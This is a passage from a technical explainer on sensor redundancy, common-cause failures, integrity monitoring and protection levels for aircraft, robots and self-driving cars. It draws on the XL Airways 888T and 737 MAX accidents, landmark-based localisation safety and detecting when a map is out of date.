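That figure depends on the failures being independent. In a common-cause failure, one event such as icing, a software error or a maintenance mistake disables several sensors together. Engineers often model this with a fraction $\beta$ of failures that affect every unit. If $\beta$ is a tenth, the probability becomes

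$$\beta p + 3\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 \approx 10^{-5} + 2.4 \times 10^{-8}$$

which is about 1 in 100,000, more than 300 times the independent figure. Nearly all of it comes from the first term.

Shared causes dominate once $\beta p$ exceeds $3p^2$, which means once $\beta$ exceeds $3p$, or 0.03%. So even if only one failure in 3,000 has a shared cause, shared causes account for about half the risk. Adding more copies of the same sensor doesn't reduce that risk. With five sensors, the probability that three fail independently is about 1 in 100 billion, but the common-cause term is still 1 in 100,000.

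If the robot can safely stop, two sensors may be a better choice than three. If it stops whenever the two readings differ, a sensor failure will stop it about once in 5,000 hours. If failures are independent, the probability that both sensors fail in the same hour is 1 in 100 million, a third of the probability that two of three voting sensors do. The third sensor lets the robot keep working after a fault, which is essential for an aircraft but only convenient for a warehouse cart.

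### Two frozen sensors and one that worked

On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320 on a check flight before its return to its owner, crashed into the sea near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. Albright (2016) reproduces the findings of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau. Three days before the crash, workers had rinsed the aircraft without protecting its three angle-of-attack sensors, and water had entered two of them. The sensors' external vanes are heated, but the Flight Safety Foundation notes that the insides of the sensors are not. The water froze during the cruise and locked the two vanes at 4.2° and 3.8°.

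The readings from the two frozen vanes were correct when the vanes froze, so all three sensors agreed. Like an entry in an outdated map, those readings became wrong only when the situation changed. About 40 minutes later, the crew slowed the aircraft at low altitude to test the automatic protections against stalling. The true angle of attack rose while the two frozen sensors continued to report cruise values, and the protections never came on. The stall warning did sound, and the investigators concluded from this that the third sensor was working.

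The BEA found that two sensors had become blocked at nearly the same time and at nearly the same angle, which disabled the protections, and that the monitoring system had not warned the crew. A two-out-of-three vote fails when two wrong sensors agree, and here the same rinse had blocked both sensors and caused their values to match. The BEA also blamed the crew's improvised test and their handling of the stall, so the bad vote was one of several causes.

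In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 stuck at 4.5°, just above the 4.2° limit for the aircraft's speed, and the automatic protection pushed the nose down (Aviation Safety Network, *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 171411*). The third sensor was correct, but the flight computer rejected its reading because it was programmed to accept two similar values as correct. The aircraft's fault display also showed the third sensor as defective. EASA's *Angle of Attack Sensors* (2015) records that the crew regained control.

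Bureau Veritas' directive *Angle of attack sensors simultaneous positioning at high angle* (1991) had already required changes to some A320s because two sensors could move to a high angle together and cause a nose-down command. A later rule from the US Department of Transportation required new flight-computer software across the A320 family to better detect blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

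### One sensor when two were available

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its MCAS function, which automatically pushed the nose down when the angle seemed too high, used only one of them. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes the Indonesian final report, which lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors. The investigation of the second crash, summarised in SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, attributed the loss of control to a wrong reading from a single source. It added that the crew had no applicable procedure or training that would have enabled them to recover.

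Even the simplest scheme would have detected a large disagreement here. Comparing two sensors can't show which one is wrong, but the aircraft can fly without MCAS, so a disagreement is enough reason to switch it off. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) concluded, as quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee, that the revised MCAS uses both sensors and has safeguards against erroneous readings. The FAA also required an alert for pilots when the two sensors disagree, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*.

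The same comparison would not have saved flight 888T, whose two frozen sensors were only 0.4° apart.

### A physical model as the missing vote

Analytical redundancy replaces an extra copy of a sensor with a calculation from different measurements. For example, if a robot's wheels show that it is approaching a wall at 0.5 m per second, its rangefinder should read 1 m less after two seconds. If the reading hasn't changed, either the rangefinder has frozen or the wheels are slipping. These faults have different causes, so they are unlikely to occur together. A Kalman filter's innovation, the difference between a measurement and its predicted value, is the same kind of check when the prediction comes from other sensors.

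Flight 888T had such a check. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, and another subtracted the fuel used from the take-off weight. The results differed because the measured angle was wrong, and a cockpit display showed a message to check the weight. According to Albright, the crew didn't notice it. The comparison had detected the conflict that the vote missed, but it wasn't connected to the stall protections.

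Raab and Fezans tested three ways of checking an angle-of-attack sensor by calculation. They used recordings from working sensors, so any large difference between the calculated and measured values would have been a false alarm.

| Check | What it uses | Largest difference reported with sound sensors | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial angle | Attitude and velocity over the ground | About 2°, in a turn with a 42-knot wind | It ignores the wind |
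| Lift model | Air pressure, acceleration, rotation and control positions | Nearly 2°, close to a stall | Lift stops rising in proportion to the angle |
| Rate of change | Mainly rotation and acceleration | Nearly 1° per second, in abrupt pitching | Probably small timing differences between sensors |

The lift model was accurate in the turn, where the inertial angle was wrong, and the inertial angle was accurate near the stall, where the lift model failed. Together, they would compensate for each other's errors in these two cases. But the lift model isn't fully independent of the vane, because the air-pressure probes are exposed to the same weather and cleaned by the same crew.

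The near-stall recording also gives a rough idea of how the checks would respond to a frozen sensor. The true angle rose from about 9° to 17.5° in roughly a minute. If the sensor had frozen at 9°, the lift model's estimate would have reached about 15.5°, a difference of 6.5°, which is more than three times the model's error with a sound sensor. The fault would have been hard to detect with the rate check, because the angle was rising by only about 0.13° per second and the check fluctuated by up to 0.3° per second even with a sound sensor. A test that accumulates small differences, such as CUSUM, might have detected it.

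### May a map vote?

When two sensors disagree about whether a person is in the way, a robot shouldn't use its floor plan to break the tie, because the plan shows free space whether or not anyone is there. Suppose one sensor reports an obstruction in an office doorway, the other reports a clear path, and the floor plan shows free space. If the plan counts as a vote, the majority is for "clear", and the robot will drive into anyone standing in the doorway.

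A map contains evidence about permanent or slowly changing things, but it may be far less reliable than a sensor. For example, a map that shows the door as open is wrong 5% of the time, because the door is closed that often. If each sensor is wrong about the door on one visit in 10,000, the probability that the map and one sensor are both wrong, and so outvote the other sensor, is 0.05 × 0.0002, or 1 in 100,000. The majority of three independent sensors would be wrong on only 3 visits in 100 million.

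The 1 in 100,000 figure also overstates the map's reliability, because the sensors nearly always agree and the map then has no effect. When they disagree, the map decides the result and is wrong one time in 20. For a load-bearing wall, the same tie-break could be very reliable. The weight given to a map entry should therefore depend on how often that entry is wrong, as in the Bayes calculation for the doorway.

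These figures assume that map and sensor errors are independent, but often they are not. Engineers may train a perception network on labels taken from the map, or give it the map as an input. Where the map is out of date, the network may then repeat the map's error. If it does so only 20% of the time, the map and the network together outvote a correct second sensor on 1% of visits, a thousand times as often as when errors are independent.

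The position estimate can create the same dependence without any training. Suppose a robot finds its place on the map using a lidar that reads 30 cm short. The position estimate shifts by 30 cm, so the distance predicted from the map matches the lidar reading. A camera that measures the distance correctly then appears faulty, although both "votes" against it come from the lidar. The map counts as a separate vote only if the program calculates the position without the sensor being checked, as leave-one-out position checks do.

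Expectations stored in a network's weights can't vote at all, because they give no separate prediction to count.

### Several cameras, one network

Three cameras protect a robot against a cracked lens or a loose cable, since those faults usually affect one camera at a time. If the same neural network interprets all three images, the cameras protect the robot much less well against a kind of object that the network fails to recognise. Glare, darkness and fog can also affect all three cameras at once.

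Suppose a network misses 1% of obstacles in the images from each of three cameras. If the misses were independent, at least two cameras would miss the same obstacle 0.03% of the time. But if half of the misses happen because the network doesn't recognise the object from any angle, the vote fails about 0.5% of the time, 17 times as often. If the network merges the images before it detects anything, it produces only one result, so the cameras can't be put to a vote.

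An engineer can check for this by counting shared errors. In a test with 10,000 obstacles, each camera would miss about 100. If the errors were independent, any two cameras would both miss about one obstacle, but with the shared weakness they would both miss about 50. Separate networks for each camera would probably reduce the overlap, though networks trained on the same images can fail on the same unusual objects. A radar or lidar that stops the robot for anything solid in its path, without recognising it, is a more independent check on the cameras.

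Counting failures is a workable way to measure the rate of errors as common as these. It can't confirm a rate of 3 in 100 million per hour, because one double failure would occur about every 33 million hours of operation on average. For failures that rare, engineers have to argue from the design that the sensors share no likely cause of failure, and on the A320 that argument would have had to cover how people washed the aircraft.

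## How does integrity monitoring bound the error that the tests miss?

Sensor readings can pass a chi-square gate or a vote even when the position estimate is badly wrong, as happened when the robot mistook a cabinet for the mapped wall. Integrity monitoring calculates how large the position error could be when no alarm has sounded, and compares this with the largest error allowed for the task. Aviation engineers developed it for satellite navigation in the 1980s, and robotics researchers are adapting it to robots that localise against a map.

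### Limits, levels and warnings

The largest tolerable error is the alert limit (AL). The time to alert is the longest acceptable delay between the error passing that limit and the user receiving a warning. Integrity risk is the probability that both protections fail:

$$P_{\text{HMI}} = \Pr\big(|e| > AL \;\text{ and no warning within the time to alert}\big)$$

Here $e$ is the true position error, and HMI stands for hazardously misleading information.

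A robot in operation can't observe $e$, so it computes a protection level, a bound that the true error exceeds with no more than the permitted probability. The position is available only while the protection level is below the alert limit. According to Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), a system withdraws its position when the protection level passes the limit, even if the actual error is small. False alarms reduce continuity, which is the probability that a system available at the start of an operation stays available to the end.

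*Advanced RAIM*, a Stanford University textbook chapter, gives the requirements for one type of satellite-guided landing approach. The alert limits are 35 m vertically and 40 m horizontally, the pilot must get a warning within 6 seconds, and the integrity risk may be at most 2 in 10 million per approach. The vertical error must also stay below 4 m 95% of the time. If the errors followed a bell curve, 4 m would be about two standard deviations and 35 m about seventeen, so ordinary noise would practically never reach the alert limit, and the danger comes from faults.

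A protection level can be wrong. *The Role of Integrity Monitoring in Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Nayak and Barth, 2025) gives the example of a roadside lidar that tracks a car with a protection level of 0.4 m. When another object partly hides the car, the error jumps to 1.0 m. The car is still safe because the alert limit is 1.5 m, but the information is misleading. If the error grew past 1.5 m while the protection level stayed at 0.4 m, the information would be hazardously misleading.

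### Leaving out one satellite at a time

A GPS receiver uses its measured distances to satellites to solve for its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs at least four satellites. A fifth provides a check. In its classical form, receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses this redundancy to look for a single faulty satellite. It tests whether the measured distances agree with the calculated position, much as the NIS test does.

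Advanced RAIM allows for several faults at once and for satellites from several systems, such as GPS and Galileo. The Stanford chapter bases it on solution separation, in which the receiver calculates its position from all the satellites, then recalculates it without each satellite that might be faulty. If any of the recalculated positions is too far from the original, the receiver raises an alarm.

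The same comparison gives the protection level. Let $\hat{x}$ be the full solution and $\hat{x}_i$ the solution without source $i$, with errors $e$ and $e_i$. Their separation is $\Delta_i = \hat{x} - \hat{x}_i$, so $e = e_i + \Delta_i$ and

$$|e| \le |e_i| + |\Delta_i|$$

If source $i$ is the faulty one, $\hat{x}_i$ never used it, so $e_i$ contains only ordinary noise with a known standard deviation $\sigma_i$. If no alarm has sounded, $|\Delta_i|$ is at most the alarm threshold $T_i$. The protection level against a fault in source $i$ is therefore

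$$PL_i = T_i + K\sigma_i$$

where the multiplier $K$ depends on the permitted risk. The size of the fault doesn't appear in the formula, so nobody has to guess how large a fault might be. The overall protection level is the largest of these figures, including $K\sigma$ for the case without a fault.

### Four landmarks in a corridor

*Quantifying Robot Localization Safety* (Abdul Hafez, Duenas Arana and colleagues, 2020) applied solution separation to robots that localise with mapped landmarks. In a corridor with four landmarks, for example, each landmark fixes the robot's position along the corridor with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and the robot averages the four results.

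The full solution has a standard deviation of 0.2/√4 = 0.10 m, and each solution with one landmark left out has 0.2/√3 = 0.115 m. The variance of their difference is $\sigma_i^2 - \sigma^2$ rather than the sum of their variances, because the two solutions share three landmarks. The difference therefore has a standard deviation of 0.058 m. With a threshold of 4 standard deviations, the robot raises an alarm when any difference exceeds 0.23 m.

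Suppose someone moves one landmark by 1 m. That landmark has a quarter of the weight, so the full solution shifts by 0.25 m, while the solution without it doesn't change. The two solutions are then 4.3 standard deviations apart, which is just above the threshold, so with noise a single check would catch the fault about 63% of the time. If the landmark moves by 0.5 m, the separation is about 2.2 standard deviations, and the robot will nearly always miss the fault and keep an error of 0.125 m.

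With a multiplier of $K = 5$, the protection level against one moved landmark is

$$4 \times 0.058 + 5 \times 0.115 \approx 0.81 \text{ m}$$

The robot may use its position for a task with an alert limit of 1 m but not for one with a limit of 0.5 m. The 0.5 m task is ruled out even when every landmark is in place and the real error is 10 cm, because the robot cannot verify either condition.

The threshold also determines continuity. Together the four comparisons raise a false alarm at most once in about 4,000 checks, or nine times an hour at ten independent checks a second. A threshold of 5 would reduce the rate to one every twelve hours but raise the protection level to 0.87 m.

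With eight landmarks, the protection level falls further, to 0.49 m, just inside the stricter limit. Chen, Abdul Hafez and colleagues developed a way to find the fewest places where an operator has to add landmarks to make localisation safe (*Landmark Augmentation for Mobile Robot Localization Safety*, 2021).

### How many landmarks could be wrong at once?

The protection level of 0.81 m covers one moved landmark, but two may have moved. To account for this, Abdul Hafez and colleagues calculate the integrity risk as a sum over all the combinations of faults, each weighted by its probability:

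$$P_{\text{HMI}} \le \sum_i P(H_i)\; 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{T_i - AL}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

$P(H_i)$ is the probability that exactly the sources in combination $i$ are faulty, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. $T_i$ is zero for the fault-free case. Suppose each landmark in the corridor independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. The robot also compares its position with solutions that leave out two landmarks, again with a threshold of 4 standard deviations. It makes no comparison for three or more faults, so the calculation assumes that these always cause a dangerous error.

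| Landmarks wrong | Probability | Contribution to risk, 1 m limit | Contribution to risk, 0.5 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.996 | negligible | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| One | $4 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1 \times 10^{-13}$ | $8 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Two | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1 \times 10^{-10}$ | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Three or four | $4 \times 10^{-9}$ | $4 \times 10^{-9}$ | $4 \times 10^{-9}$ |

Abdul Hafez and colleagues required a risk below $10^{-7}$. The total risk is about $4 \times 10^{-9}$ with the 1 m limit, well below that, but about $8 \times 10^{-5}$ with the 0.5 m limit, some 800 times too high.

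The number of fault combinations grows quickly. A robot that uses 30 landmark detections at the same fault rate has to consider up to three simultaneous faults to meet $10^{-7}$, which makes 4,525 combinations. If faults were a hundred times rarer, it would have to consider only the 30 single faults.

In *Recursive Integrity Monitoring for Mobile Robot Localization Safety* (2019), Duenas Arana, Abdul Hafez and colleagues considered it impractical to run a separate filter for every combination of faults, even with sparse landmark maps. Their method uses one Kalman filter and sums its NIS over a short window of recent readings. For each combination of faults, it searches for the errors that do most to push the position estimate beyond the alert limit without setting off the alarm. It treats faults from before the window as an unknown error in the starting position. They note that the filter's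 covariance alone isn't a sufficient safety measure, because it stays the same when a fault shifts the estimate.

In the simulation, the risk peaked where the robot passed from an area with landmarks 30 m apart to one with landmarks 8 m apart, because the landmarks in view were badly placed for determining its sideways position. On a real map of tree trunks, cutting the lidar's range from 25 m to 20 m raised the risk significantly. A planner could use such figures to choose a route with better landmarks.

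Abdul Hafez and colleagues compared this chi-square approach with solution separation on a car that drove round a university campus, locating itself with lamp posts, tree trunks and precise GPS. With an alert limit of 0.5 m to either side, the calculated risk was below $10^{-7}$ 92% of the time with solution separation and 85% with the chi-square method. Both methods used the same data, so the difference came from how tightly each bounded the risk. In simulations with many measurements, however, the chi-square method gave the tighter bound.

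### When the robot picks the wrong landmark

Unlike a satellite signal, a lamp post carries no identifier, so a robot has to match each post it detects to one on the map. It can get this wrong even when every sensor works and nothing has moved. *Local Nearest Neighbor Integrity Risk Evaluation for Robot Navigation* (Duenas Arana, Joerger and Spenko, 2018) derives a bound on this risk for robots that match each detection to the nearest candidate. *A New Approach to Unwanted-Object Detection in GNSS/LiDAR-Based Navigation* (Joerger, Duenas Arana and colleagues, 2018) deals with objects that aren't on the map, such as a parked van that the robot mistakes for a landmark.

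With $n$ landmarks in view there are $n!$ ways to match them to the map, or 24 for four landmarks and 3.6 million for ten. The usual rule is to choose the matching with the smallest NIS. *Data Association Using Innovation Projections for Landmark-Based Localization* (Joerger, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) improves on this rule by using the fact that wrong matches produce predictable innovations. If the robot swaps two posts, the map determines the size and direction of the resulting innovation, but the NIS uses only the size. The new method averages the predicted innovations over all the wrong matchings, then measures the component of each candidate's innovation along that average direction. For the correct matching, this component is zero apart from noise.

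An indoor test of both rules used four cylinders as landmarks and an alert limit of 0.25 m. The calculated risk rose to 10% within three seconds with the NIS rule but stayed below 1 in 100,000 throughout with the new rule. Most of this gap is probably due to the NIS rule's looser bound rather than more frequent errors. In a separate simulation, neither rule made a wrong match in 10,000 runs, yet the NIS bound was orders of magnitude higher for part of the route. A loose bound is safe, but it takes robots out of service even when they are working correctly.

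In an outdoor test, the landmarks included a cluster of temporary posts at a construction site. Such posts are close together and look alike, so a robot can mismatch them, and their removal can leave the map out of date. The derivation also assumes that the robot detects exactly the landmarks on its map, so other routines must handle missing and extra objects.

### Cameras, whole scans and particle filters

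Visual navigation has had much less work on integrity monitoring than satellite navigation, according to *Improving Visual Place Recognition Based Robot Navigation By Verifying Localization Estimates* (2024). One difficulty is that classical RAIM assumes at most one faulty measurement. *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019) points out that each visual feature supplies two or three measurements, depending on the camera, so a single bad feature violates that assumption.

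Many robots slide a whole lidar scan over the map until it fits, rather than using separate landmarks, so there is no short list of sources to leave out one by one. *Analytical and Empirical Navigation Safety Evaluation of a Tightly Integrated Lidar/IMU* calls rigorous risk calculation for such methods "an unsolved and cumbersome problem" and uses landmarks for that reason. *Toward Certifying Maps for Safe Registration-based Localization Under Adverse Conditions* (2023) adds that even a guarantee of detecting faults would not show that a map supports good localisation. In a smooth tunnel, for instance, a perfect scan of the walls can't fix the robot's position along the tunnel.

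Particle filters can handle many faults without listing every combination. They represent the position as a cloud of weighted guesses, or particles, which can form two separate groups when the evidence supports two places. *Reliable GNSS Localization Against Multiple Faults Using a Particle Filter Framework* (Gupta and Gao, 2021) describes a filter for city streets, where buildings reflect several satellite signals at once. The filter adjusts the weight of each satellite measurement together with the weights of the particles, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of measurements. *A Particle Filtering Framework for Integrity Risk of GNSS-Camera Sensor Fusion* (Mohanty, Gupta and Gao, 2021) describes a method that adds a camera. The method matches the camera image to a map to get a probability for each position, then checks how far this distribution differs from the one based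 on the satellite measurements.

Gupta and Gao acknowledge that filters are inaccurate at the very low probabilities that integrity depends on. With 1,000 equally weighted particles, for example, a filter can't represent a nonzero probability below 1 in 1,000. They therefore estimate the risk from both the particles and the disagreement among the satellite measurements.

### How small must the error be on a road?

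Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019), in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, derived alert limits for self-driving cars at Ford. They aimed to match the safety record of US commercial aviation, about one death per 4 billion vehicle miles, compared with one per 85 million on US roads in 2016. They assumed that one failure in a hundred leads to a fatal crash, and divided the permitted failures between the driving software and the rest of the car. This allows localisation to fail about once in 100 million hours.

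The alert limits follow from the geometry, since the car has to know that it is inside its lane.

| Road | Sideways limit | Lengthways limit | Sideways error, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.57 m | 1.40 m | 0.20 m |
| Local street | 0.29 m | 0.29 m | 0.10 m |

These limits are far stricter than the 40 m limit for a landing aircraft, and the corridor robot with four landmarks would meet neither sideways limit. With landmarks of the same kind and the same multipliers, it would need seven landmarks for the freeway and eighteen for the local street.

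*Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles* (2023) criticises these limits as far too restrictive for real use because they depend only on the shape of the road. Drifting over the outer line of a freeway may be harmless, but drifting into the next lane is dangerous if another car is there. The paper proposes a penalty that depends on which line the car crosses and the size of the gap in the next lane. This would make the limit more realistic, but the car would then have to perceive the traffic reliably to know how accurate its position must be.

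Errors in the map also count toward the permitted error. For cars with driver assistance, *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) divides the error budget equally between the live position estimate and the map. A car with a perfect position estimate could still fail the requirement if the lane lines are in the wrong place on its map.

The campus test's limit of $10^{-7}$ applies to each moment, while Reid and colleagues' figure applies to each hour, so the two can't be compared directly. At ten checks a second, a risk of $10^{-7}$ per check could add up to 0.36% per hour if the errors were independent. Real errors last for many checks, so the hourly risk is lower, but calculating it requires a model of how long errors last.

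### Can anyone believe a risk of one in a billion?

As with the voting sensors, testing alone can't confirm such small risks. *Receding Horizon Integrity*, by Spenko and Joerger, cites a calculation that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that they are safer than today's. An integrity calculation instead uses quantities that engineers can measure more easily. For example, about 3,000 fault-free landmark detections in a row would support a fault rate of 1 in 1,000.

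The calculation then multiplies and extrapolates these measurements, so small errors in them have large effects. Duenas Arana and colleagues assume that a landmark's fault rate comes from limited experiments. If the true rate in the corridor were 1 in 100, the risk for the 1 m limit would rise a thousandfold, from $4 \times 10^{-9}$ to $4 \times 10^{-6}$, and fail the requirement. Adding comparisons for three faults would reduce it only to about $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Fault rates also differ between places, so a rate measured in a quiet office may not hold in a warehouse that staff rearrange every week.

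The assumption that errors follow a bell curve is another weak point. Reid and colleagues' 95% figures are about a third of their alert limits, which is the ratio a bell curve gives for a risk of $10^{-8}$. If 1% of a robot's position errors instead come from a bell curve three times as wide, the overall standard deviation rises by only 4%, which few tests would detect, but errors beyond five of the original standard deviations become about 1,700 times as likely.

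Engineers respond with overbounding, using a bell curve wide enough to cover the real tails. *Advanced RAIM* assumes such a curve always exists, but the curve can be too wide to be useful. On the worst day of Kharwar's campus recordings, 1% of the GPS fixes were more than 235 m off. A curve that covers them needs a standard deviation of about 77 m in each direction, so a protection level of five standard deviations would be nearly 400 m.

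Errors with a shared cause are harder still to bound. If a surveyor measured the whole corridor from the wrong starting point, all four landmarks are wrong by the same amount, every separation is close to zero and the robot detects nothing. *Advanced RAIM* calls the satellite equivalent a wide fault, and records two in the Russian GLONASS system. Aircraft can compare several satellite systems with separate operators, and the designers consider simultaneous wide faults in two of them too unlikely to matter. A robot usually has only one map. If the chance of a map-wide error is 1 in 100,000, the integrity risk can be 100 times the $10^{-7}$ requirement, however reliable each landmark is. An independent position source, or a monitor that checks whether the map is current, addresses this risk better than more landmarks from the same survey.

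*Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, October 2026) separates two questions that are easy to confuse. Integrity concerns whether the risk of using a dangerously wrong position without a warning is low enough for a particular operation. Credibility concerns whether the evidence and the model justify the reported uncertainty or risk. If a robot's position estimate gets worse but the robot reports this and stops in time, its accuracy is poor but its reported uncertainty can still be credible. The reported uncertainty is not credible if the robot ignores a dependence between two sensors, even if its position is only a centimetre off today. A single dangerous error without a warning doesn't settle either question, because even a sound model leaves some risk.

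Integrity monitoring depends on credible error estimates, as the simulated drone tracker with the misleadingly low NIS shows. Its real errors were about 2.4 times as large as it reported, so a protection level at five reported standard deviations would have been at about two real ones. Even with a correct integrity formula, the error would have exceeded that level roughly 4% of the time, rather than once in two million.

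Another approach replaces probabilities with hard limits on each sensor's error. *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry with On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level* (2026) calculates the region that must contain the robot if no sensor error exceeds its limit. This avoids assuming that errors follow a bell curve, but the guarantee no longer holds if even one error exceeds its limit. In experiments on several mobile robots, the region always contained the true position, though this is weak evidence about rare failures.

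*Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), a paper on locating cars in road tunnels, calls its error bound only a "candidate" protection level. Removing the word "candidate" would require evidence of how often the bound covers the true error, how often the system wrongly reports that it is safe, and how quickly it warns.

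## How can a robot tell a changed world from a faulty observation?

Once a robot has detected a conflict, it has to decide whether to change its map. One reading is rarely enough, so most methods combine several readings with an estimate of how often that part of the world changes.

### Occupancy grids that forget

An occupancy grid holds a probability $p$ that each cell is filled, usually in the form of log-odds, $\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Log-odds of zero mean 50%, and negative values mean that the cell is probably free. Each reading $z_t$ adds a fixed amount:

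$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \ln\frac{p(\text{filled} \mid z_t)}{1 - p(\text{filled} \mid z_t)}$$

Suppose a "filled" reading on its own implies a 70% chance that the cell is filled, and a "free" reading implies a 40% chance. Each "filled" reading then adds 0.85 to the cell's log-odds, and each "free" reading subtracts 0.41. After 10,000 "free" readings in an open doorway, the log-odds are about −4,055. If someone then shuts the door, the robot needs about 4,800 "filled" readings before the map shows the doorway as more likely blocked than clear. At ten readings a second, that takes eight minutes. The delay occurs because the formula adds up all the readings as if the cell had never changed.

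A simple remedy is to limit how certain a cell can become. If the log-odds can't fall below −2, which means a 12% chance that the cell is filled, three "filled" readings are enough to update the doorway. But three faulty readings in a row would have the same effect, so the limit helps the map follow real changes more quickly but also makes it easier to corrupt.

Another remedy is decay, in which the program shrinks a cell's log-odds towards zero while the robot isn't looking at it. If the log-odds halve every day, a cell that was 12% likely to be filled is at 27% after one day, 38% after two, and back to almost 50% after a week. A plain grid applies the same decay to every cell, which may be reasonable for a door but discards good information about a load-bearing wall.

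### What an unmapped object can explain

The museum robots' sensor model allowed for obstacles that weren't on the map. A common model of this kind combines four explanations for each distance reading: the beam hit the mapped surface, it hit an unmapped object in front of that surface, no echo came back, or the reading is random.

In the hallway example, the map predicted a door 2.4 m ahead and the sensor read 0.9 m because of a trolley. Suppose the four explanations have weights of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%. The mapped door can't explain the reading, which is 30 standard deviations too short for a sensor with 5 cm of noise. Suppose also that unmapped objects become less likely with distance, at a rate of 0.5 per metre, and that random readings are spread evenly over 10 m. The probability density at 0.9 m is then 0.091 for an unmapped object and 0.005 for a random reading, so there is a 95% chance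 that an unmapped object is in the hallway.

If the sensor had read 3.9 m instead, an unmapped object could not explain the reading, because an object in front of the door can only shorten it. The explanation would have to be an opened door, a wrong position estimate or a bad measurement. A reading that is too long is therefore more suspicious than one that is too short, at least where people and trolleys come and go.

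Driving a short distance can help distinguish objects from sensor faults. Suppose a lidar reports something 2 m away and 20° to the left. If it is a stationary object, it should be 1.1 m away at 38° after the robot drives 1 m forward. An artefact inside the sensor would probably still appear at 2 m and 20°, but so would a person walking alongside the robot. An error in the position estimate looks different because it displaces every mapped surface in view, not just one.

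### Giving each object a survival probability

A persistence filter replaces uniform decay with a separate estimate of how long each feature lasts. Saavedra-Ruiz, Nashed and colleagues (2025), in *Perpetua*, set out the original version, by Rosen and colleagues. Each feature has an unknown survival time $T$, and a prior gives the probability of each possible value. The detector has two known error rates, a probability $P_M$ of missing a feature that is there and a probability $P_F$ of reporting one that isn't. After a series of observations $Y$, the probability that the feature is still present at time $t$ is

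$$P(T \ge t \mid Y) = \frac{P(Y \mid T \ge t)\; P(T \ge t)}{P(Y)}$$

The term $P(T \ge t)$ falls as time passes. The term $P(Y \mid T \ge t)$ is a product with a factor of $1 - P_M$ for each detection and $P_M$ for each miss. The denominator sums the probability of the same observations over every moment at which the feature might have vanished and the case where it hasn't vanished yet.

How a robot should interpret a missed detection depends heavily on how long the object usually stays in place. *Which Objects Stay?* (Canh, Zhang and Chong, 2026) lists typical lifetimes of 5 to 14 days for things like chairs and 10 years for fixtures like fridges. Suppose a robot saw a chair and a fridge three days ago and now detects neither. Its detector misses 20% of objects that are present and has a 1% false-alarm rate. If the chair's expected stay is 10 days, it had a 74% chance of still being there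 before the robot looked, and the miss lowers that to 37%. The fridge still has a 99.6% chance of being there after the miss. The robot should start to suspect that the chair is gone, but the detector probably just missed the fridge.

A robot's failure to detect a mapped object is evidence of change only if the object's location was in view. HiPer, a system built by Canh and colleagues, therefore records a hit, a miss, or no evidence for each object on each visit. It checks visibility by tracing lines through the depth image. If a wall or a person blocked the view, the visit leaves the object's record unchanged.

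Lifetimes based on an object's category have two weaknesses. The robot may get the category wrong, and in Canh and colleagues' data a widely used recognition model named the exact type of only about a third of the tracked objects. Some objects also move more often than others of the same type. People may carry one mug around the office, for example, while another stays in place holding pens. *PreSIST* (2026) obtains the prior for each object from a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. HiPer finds the training objects most similar to the new one in appearance and size, and uses the record of how long they stayed in place.

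HiPer then adjusts each object's estimate as evidence comes in. For example, two mugs with an expected stay of two days each start with a 61% chance of staying one more day. If this prior has the same weight as 32 daily observations, seeing one mug in place 32 days in a row raises its chance to about 80%. If the other mug moves every second day over the same period, its chance falls to about 55%. HiPer keeps a mug's record when the mug moves. It decides whether a recognised object has moved by applying a 99% chi-square gate to its position.

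HiPer predicted which objects would remain more accurately than a persistence filter with fixed rates in 116 of the 120 simulated sequences held back from training. It also learns how changeable a building is as a whole by comparing the number of objects that have disappeared with the number it expected to disappear.

The original persistence filter also treats a vanished feature as permanently gone, so it is a poor model of an office door that is open on weekdays and shut at weekends. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues pair each persistence filter with an "emergence" filter for the time until a feature reappears, and keep several possible timing patterns for each feature. If a door usually reopens on Monday, a robot has no reason to change its map when it finds the door shut on Saturday.

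### Comparing a road with its map

Changes to roads are rare, so researchers long had few real examples to test on. In *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays (2021) released the first public dataset of real changes, which they found by searching thousands of hours of driving by a fleet of autonomous cars. It contains 1,000 recordings, each 30 to 90 seconds long, from six US cities. In 200 of them, the lane markings or crosswalks no longer match the car's map.

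Their detector draws the stored map as it should look from the car's front camera, leaving out anything the lidar shows is hidden behind another object. It stacks this drawing with the camera image and a copy of that image in which another network has labelled the road, lane markings and crosswalks. A neural network then uses the stack to classify the map as matching or out of date. Stacking the images at the start is important because it lines up each painted line with its counterpart on the map. A network that processed the map and camera image separately and combined the results later did no better than guessing on real changes.

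Lambert and Hays kept all the real changes for testing. For training, they took correct maps and edited them automatically, for example by deleting a crosswalk or adding a bike lane. The scores below average the accuracy on changed and unchanged scenes, so guessing gives 50%.

| Input to the network | Artificial changes | Real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | 84% | 54% |
| Map and camera image | 86% | 68% |
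| Map, camera image and labels | 84% | 72% |

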